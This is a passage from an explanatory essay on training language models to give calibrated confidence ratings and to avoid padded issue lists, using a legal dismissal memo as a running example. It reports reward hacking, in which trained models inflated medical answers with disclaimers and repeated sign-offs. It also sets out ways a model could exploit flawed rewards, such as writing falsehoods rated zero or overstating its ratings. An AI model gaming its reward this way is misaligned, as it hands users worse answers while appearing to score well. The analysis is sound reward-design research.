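| Trained with the product | 49.7% | 74.1% | 0.311 | 0.305 |
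| Trained with the minimum | 53.7% | 78.8% | 0.258 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 71.9% | 0.130 | 0.104 |

Both methods improved the ratings, and the minimum worked better. Wu and colleagues also measured how much the ratio of right to wrong steps rises when a reader ignores steps rated below a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. On their logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.301 with the minimum and 0.183 with the product, compared with 0.027 before training. A reader could use these ratings to decide which steps to check, but not as probabilities. The model trained with the minimum had a Brier score of about 0.25, the same as it would have had by rating every step at 0.54.

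The minimum worked well, which is a little surprising because only the lowest rating affects the reward. Ratings of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 get the same reward as 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, so the reward doesn't encourage honest ratings of the better steps. The model probably learned a general way to express doubt from the weakest steps and applied it to the others.

This approach doesn't suit a legal memo, because a memo has no final answer that depends on every entry. If the non-compete clause is irrelevant, for example, the retaliation claim is unaffected. A developer would have to score each issue separately against the answer key, which takes more work but gives the model much clearer feedback.

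Wu and colleagues also took confidence from an auxiliary network that predicts the reward during training. It was very well calibrated for whole solutions, with an ECE of 0.061 on BeyondAIME. It was misleading for individual steps, because it predicted whether the final answer would be right. Its confidence fell when the model identified a contradiction, but not at the earlier step where the mistake occurred.

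### Thresholds, scoring formulas and new subjects

Wu and colleagues' first attempt, which put a random confidence threshold in each prompt, failed. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the trained model refused to answer about equally often at every threshold. It refused too much even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty. It made fewer errors overall, but raising the threshold did not improve the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

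The penalty for wrong answers, which had no upper limit, may partly explain this. The version with stated confidences used both smaller penalties and a different format, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. For now, though, a lawyer who wants a shorter memo would do better to apply her own cut-off to the confidence ratings a model has been trained to give than to tell the model to list only issues above 70 percent.

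The same research is one of the few studies to compare scoring formulas. For whole answers on AIME 2024, the model trained on the quadratic score had an ECE of 0.032 and ranked right answers above wrong ones in 95.5% of pairings. With the capped logarithmic rule, the figures were 0.075 and 89.4%. The logarithmic version was better at removing errors across different thresholds. Wu and colleagues used different training algorithms for the two because the logarithmic reward was less stable, so the formulas may not explain the whole difference.

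They also tested the model trained on the quadratic score on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Its ECE was 0.459, down from 0.821 before training and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The paper presents this as evidence that calibration is a skill that transfers to new subjects. But the small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.459 means its confidence averaged roughly 50%. Under the quadratic score, it would lose 0.28 points per answer. Training on one subject evidently helps on another, but the ratings of a model trained on tax disputes may still be unreliable in employment cases.

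### A rating after every sentence

Long-form text resembles a memo more closely than a mathematical solution does, because one false sentence need not affect the rest. In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B each to write a paragraph about a person, place or other subject and rate its confidence in each sentence from 0 to 10. The reward compared each rating with a fact-checker's score for the sentence and averaged the results. During reinforcement learning, the fact-checker was a frozen copy of the model with access to search results. GPT-4o checked the facts in the final tests, and on a sample of 312 sentences its scores correlated at 0.88 with those of two human checkers.

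Llama first learned the format by imitating examples with correct ratings. Reinforcement learning then lowered its ECE on new subjects of the same kind from 0.151 to 0.082 and raised the correlation between its ratings and the facts from 0.59 to 0.63. On two other sets of subjects, ECE fell from 0.261 to 0.111 and from 0.278 to 0.051. Without this training, Llama was better calibrated on the first set, with an ECE of 0.060, but its ratings were barely informative, with a correlation of only 0.09 with the facts.

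The model's paragraphs averaged 131 words after training, compared with 134 before, and the average factuality score was practically unchanged. This is reassuring because the reward is an average over sentences, which could have encouraged the model to write less and stick to easy facts. However, Zhang and colleagues combined the confidence reward with smaller rewards for qualities such as informativeness, and penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior. Either of these could have kept the length stable.

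Their reward has another weakness, which the model apparently did not exploit. In the code they published, a false sentence rated 0 earns about 31.6 points, and a true one rated 10 earns about 33.1. A sentence with an even chance of being true earns only about 27.7 on average with an honest rating of 5. A model would score higher by replacing a doubtful sentence with an obvious falsehood and rating it 0. In a memo, that would mean listing the color of the warehouse as an issue in place of the handbook. The quadratic score removes this incentive because an issue that is certain to be a miss earns nothing.

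The code also raises each score to the power of 1.5 to exaggerate the difference between good and bad ratings, so the reward is no longer exactly proper. If a sentence has a 90 percent chance of being true, the best rating is about 0.92. This distortion is harmless here because the model can only choose whole numbers from 0 to 10. A developer who transforms a proper score should still check whether honest ratings earn the best expected score.

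Zhang and colleagues report that their logarithmic reward improved calibration more than linear and squared versions did. Wu and colleagues' calibration results suggest the opposite, so experiments have not yet shown which formula trains models best.

They also found that when the model rated the sentences of a finished text one after another, hiding its earlier ratings raised ECE from 0.025 to 0.044 and lowered the correlation with the facts from 0.57 to 0.43. The earlier ratings seem to give the model a reference point, so a developer whose model rates the issues in a memo one by one should let it see its earlier ratings.

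In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) also worked with long answers, but they trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and then omit the unreliable material from the answer or play it down. The models learn to imitate labels produced by fact-checking against a search engine, so the method uses no scoring rule. For Qwen3-14B, a measure combining the share and number of supported claims rose from 67.5 to 73.1, averaged over five benchmarks. A lawyer would get a more accurate memo this way, but it would probably omit the non-compete clause.

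### Training a model only to rate

A developer can also train only the ratings, not the answers. For *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model answer 2,000 HotPotQA questions and state a percentage after each answer. Before writing the percentage, a language model assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. The training penalty is the average Brier score over those numbers, weighted by their probabilities, so the model learns from every possible rating of each answer. The researchers proved that the penalty is lowest when the model assigns all the probability to the percentage closest to the true probability that its answer is correct.

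Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. On HotPotQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B. The same training can evidently work much better on one model than on another of similar size. Across HotPotQA and four other question sets, Llama's average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108.

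The trained models could also use grades without further training. Li and colleagues asked Llama for high, medium or low confidence instead of a percentage, and compared its grades across pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer got the higher grade in 65% of pairs (counting ties as half), compared with 57% before training. A developer could train a model on percentages and show the lawyer three grades, although someone would still have to check what each grade means in practice.

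The models trained in these experiments are small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how much a calibration reward would help a frontier model that already ranks its answers well. Another way to use the method is to have a small trained model rate a larger model's answers. When Li and colleagues used their trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, the average ECE was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings. Ranking improved less, with the share of pairings ranked correctly rising from 59% to 63%.

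A separate rater has another advantage for issue lists. Because it doesn't choose what goes on the list, it can't raise its score by adding easy non-issues or merging weak items, so even a plain Brier penalty would be enough to train it. The model that writes the list would still need a reward that discourages padding, such as the sum of quadratic scores based on the rater's numbers. The writer could then gain from filler that the rater tends to overrate only if the answer key also accepted it, since a false issue always loses points under the quadratic score.

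## Experiments that discourage padding without asking for ratings

Developers can also try to stop padding directly by penalizing unnecessary material or long lists. The model then doesn't have to state probabilities, which removes the risk of inaccurate ones. Developers introduced most of these methods because coverage rewards had made answers much longer and worse during training.

### Padding under coverage rewards

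*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with rubrics that mostly reward things an answer should contain. During training, the model's success on those items rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on items that penalize errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which fit almost any medical answer.

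Three frontier models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

The grader in this run agreed with the three frontier models on about 92% of rubric items, so its mistakes are unlikely to be the main cause. The rubrics are probably the main cause, but the evidence is only correlational because no run used rubrics with more prohibitions. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the same model's answers became 1.7 times as long, and judges again rated them less concise and less accurate.

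### Splitting the credit among sentences

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same kind of medical rubrics and got even more padding. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model gave its advice, then twice signed off with "Stay well!" and continued with more of the same advice.

Their remedy, called FORK, adds a measure of precision to the reward. A language model first splits the answer into sentences, dropping greetings and headings. A grader then matches the sentences to the rubric items that the answer satisfies. Each item has one credit, split equally among its matching sentences, and a sentence that matches several items gets a share from each. The grader also picks a minimum credit for that answer, and gives a necessity score of 1 to sentences that reach it and 0 to the rest. It gives each sentence a second score, which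 is 1 if the sentence is factually correct and 0 if it isn't. The answer's precision is the share of its sentences that score 1 on both.

Suppose the answer key for the dismissal memo contains retaliation, overtime and the handbook issue. The memo has three sentences that make the retaliation point in different words and one that covers both of the other issues. Each retaliation sentence gets a third of a credit, and the last sentence gets two credits. If a sentence needs at least half a credit to count as necessary, only the last sentence qualifies, so precision is 25%. This is harsh, since the lawyer does need one of the three retaliation sentences, but the incentive is right, because deleting two of them gives the third a full credit and raises precision to 100%.

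FORK combines precision with coverage in an F-score,

(1 + β²) × precision × coverage / (β² × precision + coverage),

where a β above 1 gives more weight to coverage. With β = 1 this is the F1 score that Xie and colleagues use for legal issues. The table shows the results on the medical test set, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which it preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

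| Reward in training | Coverage | Precision | Length (original = 1) | Win rate | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | | |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Coverage, with new rubric items added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 3.6 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference of a grader | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
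| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The improvement is large. The paper's abstract gives it as 10.6% to 68.0%, and 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench, but those starting points are for the method that adds rubric items, and plain coverage training did even worse. FORK also made answers 2.6 times shorter than coverage training did, but its coverage was about three percentage points lower. Setting β to 1.25 recovered the lost coverage, bringing it to 35.8%, and answers were still 2.1 times shorter than coverage training's.

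Asking a grader which answer is better overall produced almost the same win rates as FORK. FORK's main advantage over this much simpler reward was keeping more of the coverage. Adding two general items to the rubric, one for necessary content and one for correct content, hardly helped. The win rate was 4.3%, probably because two items carry little weight among many that reward additions.

How the two measures are combined also matters. When Ryu and colleagues used the plain average of precision and coverage, coverage fell to 26.2%, because the model could make up for missing content with higher precision. An F-score limits this tradeoff because it is low whenever either measure is low.

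FORK is weakest at judging which sentences are necessary. When the researchers asked the grader directly, its answers correlated at 0.53 with the majority view of three frontier models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness. They split credits to get around this. To test the two methods, they deleted sentences from 40 answers, starting with the ones each method marked as unnecessary. Coverage hardly fell with credit splitting until 40% of the sentences were gone, but it fell steadily with direct questions.

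Applying FORK to a legal memo would expose another gap. FORK would count "She may also have claims over her non-compete clause, a job reference and her e-mails" once, as one sentence, and that sentence can pass as necessary if any of the three issues is in the key. This gives a model some reason to pack weak issues into one sentence. A developer could prevent that by treating each issue as a separate unit.

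### Limits on the length of a list

Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed padding in *AffectGPT-RL*. They trained a model to name the emotions in a video, using a score that ignores synonyms. Extra words didn't lower the score and might match something in the answer key, so the model learned to write long, repetitive lists.

The researchers tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the score by a factor below 1 when the list (L words) is longer than the key (K words).

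| Factor for an overlong list | Value for six words when the key has three | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 |
| log K / log L | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| K/L | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| 1/(L − K + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |

All three factors stopped the overlong lists and lowered the benchmark score by less than one point. With the strictest factor, the reward deteriorated during training, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. The logarithmic factor would need a correction for use in law. When the key has a single item, log K is 0, so a memo that named the one disputed issue and one other would score zero.

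Plain coverage grading divides the number of hits by K, so multiplying the score by K/L for an overlong list gives hits divided by L, which is precision. If the issues in the dismissal memo are independent, listing the best two would score 0.67 on average and listing the best three 0.65, so a model would do best to leave out the handbook issue.

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler limit. It tested 32 models on 20 invented blood-cancer cases, and the models had to list alternative diagnoses for each case. If the key has N alternative diagnoses, the grader counts only the N best entries on the model's list. It deducts one point for each entry beyond 10 or 2N, whichever is larger, and the total can't go below zero.

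The score doesn't penalize padding up to the limit of ten entries. If the key has three diagnoses, a model can list ten and have only its three best counted, so any extra entry with some chance of being right raises the expected score. As the paper describes it, the grader also labels each entry independently, so two wordings of the same correct diagnosis could perhaps take two of the N places. The models had not trained on this score and showed no sign of exploiting it. On average they earned only 43.6% of the points for alternatives, compared with 66.6% for the main diagnosis. Training a model on the score would encourage it to fill its list to the limit.

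Limiting the length of a model's reasoning can make its answers worse. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training on rubrics raised a model's benchmark score from 22.8 to 24.6 but made its reasoning and answers much longer. The researchers then reduced the reward when the reasoning exceeded about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). The reasoning became shorter, but the score dropped to 20.9, lower than before the rubric training. A model that writes an issue list probably needs to consider many weak issues to reject them, so it makes sense to limit the list but not the reasoning.

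### Critic models and nitpicks

OpenAI met the same problem when it trained models to criticize code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in programs and then rated critiques of the code. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the planted bug and more likely to contain nitpicks or problems that didn't exist. The trained critic, CriticGPT, caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, but also had a much higher rate of nitpicks and invented bugs.

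McAleese and colleagues let users adjust the balance between comprehensiveness and false claims. For each program, a search produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total score. The total was a quality score, from a model trained on contractors' ratings, plus a set number of points for each passage the critique commented on. Raising that number gave longer, more comprehensive critiques with more false claims. These points are a reading penalty with the sign reversed. The researchers did not know which setting was best. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT did better than the model alone at any setting. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as the model's but had fewer false claims, partly because the contractors deleted many of its comments.

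OpenAI's later code reviewer puts precision first, on the grounds that programmers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the value of a comment as

(chance it is correct × cost saved) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm).

If an uncaught bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10 (these times are invented), a comment is worth posting when its chance of being correct is above 15/70, or 21 percent. If the bug would waste 1,000 minutes, the threshold drops to 1.5 percent. The same formula would keep a warning about a possible missed deadline in a legal memo. But it requires a probability for every comment, so a reviewer that shows users no ratings still needs something like a probability internally.

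Current code reviewers differ widely on this trade-off. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared its own system with Claude Code on a benchmark with 1,505 reference comments. Its system found 12% to 20% of the reference comments, and 25% to 38% of the comments it made matched one. Claude Code with two of the models tested found 23% to 29%, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched. The paper credits its system's precision to a separate step that reconsiders each comment. Reconsidering doesn't always shorten a list, though. In *CR-Bench* (2026), having the reviewer reflect on its work and try again found more defects but added a lot of noise, especially with smaller models.

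### The memo with and without ratings

The table scores five versions of the dismissal memo. The F1 scores are averages over all possible answer keys, assuming the issues are independent. The length limit column gives points under Braitsch and colleagues' rule, and the last column gives the quadratic score for honest ratings. The non-issues, such as the color of the warehouse, are certain to be irrelevant, so their honest rating is 0.

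| Memo | F1 | Length limit of ten | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best two issues | 0.745 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Best three | 0.740 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| All six | 0.529 | 2.25 | 1.48 |
| All six plus four non-issues | 0.359 | 2.25 | 1.48 |
| All six plus twenty non-issues | 0.158 | 0 | 1.48 |

Of the three scores, only F1 penalizes including the four non-issues, although a small deduction for reading time would make the quadratic score penalize them too. F1 is also the strictest about issues that have a real chance of being in the key. The handbook issue, which has a 40 percent chance, is borderline, and calculating F1 from expected counts instead of averaging it over possible keys would favor including it.

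This happens because F1 is roughly 2H/(L + K), where H is the expected number of hits, L is the number of entries in the list, and K is the number of items in the key. Another entry with probability q of being a hit adds 2q to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score only if q is more than half the current F1. For the memo, that cutoff is about 0.37. A larger β lowers the cutoff, but β would have to reach about 2.75 before the non-compete clause was worth listing.

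The cutoff depends on how good the rest of the list is, not on what the lawyer wants. A weak model has a lower cutoff than a strong one, so it can pad its list more easily. On Xie and colleagues' Chinese civil cases, Gemini 3 Flash had an average F1 of 0.701, which gives a cutoff near 0.35, and Llama 3.1 8B had an average of 0.450, which gives a cutoff near 0.23.

F1 also doesn't depend on how the memo presents an issue. Adding the non-compete clause to the best three issues lowers the average F1 from 0.740 to 0.651, even if the memo labels it unlikely. A lawyer who wants to hear about unlikely issues therefore needs the ratings, or at least a separate section for those issues, which the grader scores more leniently than the rest of the memo.

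### Which mistakes each method tolerates

An overconfident model does much better under unrated scoring. In Ulesov and colleagues' test on trading programs, DeepSeek V4 Flash's overconfident flags would have a negative quadratic score, but their F1 is 0.55 whatever confidence the model states. Without ratings, the model only has to put the issues in roughly the right order and stop in the right place.

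But F1 can also be too lenient. Half of those 96 programs had a planted flaw, so a reviewer that flagged every program without reading any would have an F1 of 0.67, better than DeepSeek's. F1 rewards listing every candidate when real issues are common among them. The quadratic score would give the same reviewer 24 points if it honestly rated each flag at 0.5, but a reviewer that could tell the flawed programs from the clean ones could earn up to 48.

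Lenient graders do less damage under F1 than under quadratic scoring. A worthless entry raises the memo's F1 only if the grader accepts it more than about 37 percent of the time. Under quadratic scoring with a reading penalty of 0.005 per entry, it raises the score if the grader accepts it more than 7 percent of the time. A designer who doesn't trust the grader has good reason to prefer an F-score or a much higher reading penalty. A length limit prevents padding beyond the limit however accurate the grader is, but it doesn't stop a lenient grader from rewarding padding within it.

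FORK can catch padding within an entry, which neither ratings nor limits on the number of entries address. A memo might list only the three best issues, with honest ratings, but spend four pages on each. Sentence-level precision would penalize the repetition and any false statements in those pages. The drawback is that a grader must judge whether every sentence is necessary.

Xie and colleagues also improved issue lists without changing the score. They gave each model five issues that commonly arise in the type of dispute it was analyzing, from a collection compiled by legal experts. GPT-5.2's F1 rose from 0.542 to 0.634, and the other seven models improved too. Detailed instructions on how to identify legal issues lowered GPT-5.2's F1 to 0.475. A developer could use the same collection with rated scoring, since it helps a model find the issues however the grader scores them.

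### Combining ratings with other penalties

A developer can combine these methods with a proper scoring rule for ratings, though none of these experiments did. The safest way is to subtract a penalty from the score for each entry beyond ten, or for each unnecessary sentence. This preserves the incentive for honest ratings as long as the ratings don't affect the size of the penalty and the total can go below zero. If the score stops at zero, as it does in Braitsch and colleagues' rule, a model likely to finish below zero can overstate its ratings without further penalty.

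Multiplying is riskier. If the grader multiplies the quadratic total by Lian and colleagues' factor K/L, the model gains by overstating its ratings. The factor is larger when more of the listed issues are in the key, so good outcomes count for more than bad ones.

Putting the ratings inside the F-score fails more badly. An issue rated 0.1 would count as a tenth of an entry, so a long shot would do little harm to precision. But as the rating of any one issue rises, the expected score, calculated from expected counts, either keeps rising or keeps falling, so the best rating is always 0 or 1. The model would rate retaliation, overtime and the handbook issue at 1 and everything else at 0, and the lawyer would again get an unrated list of three.
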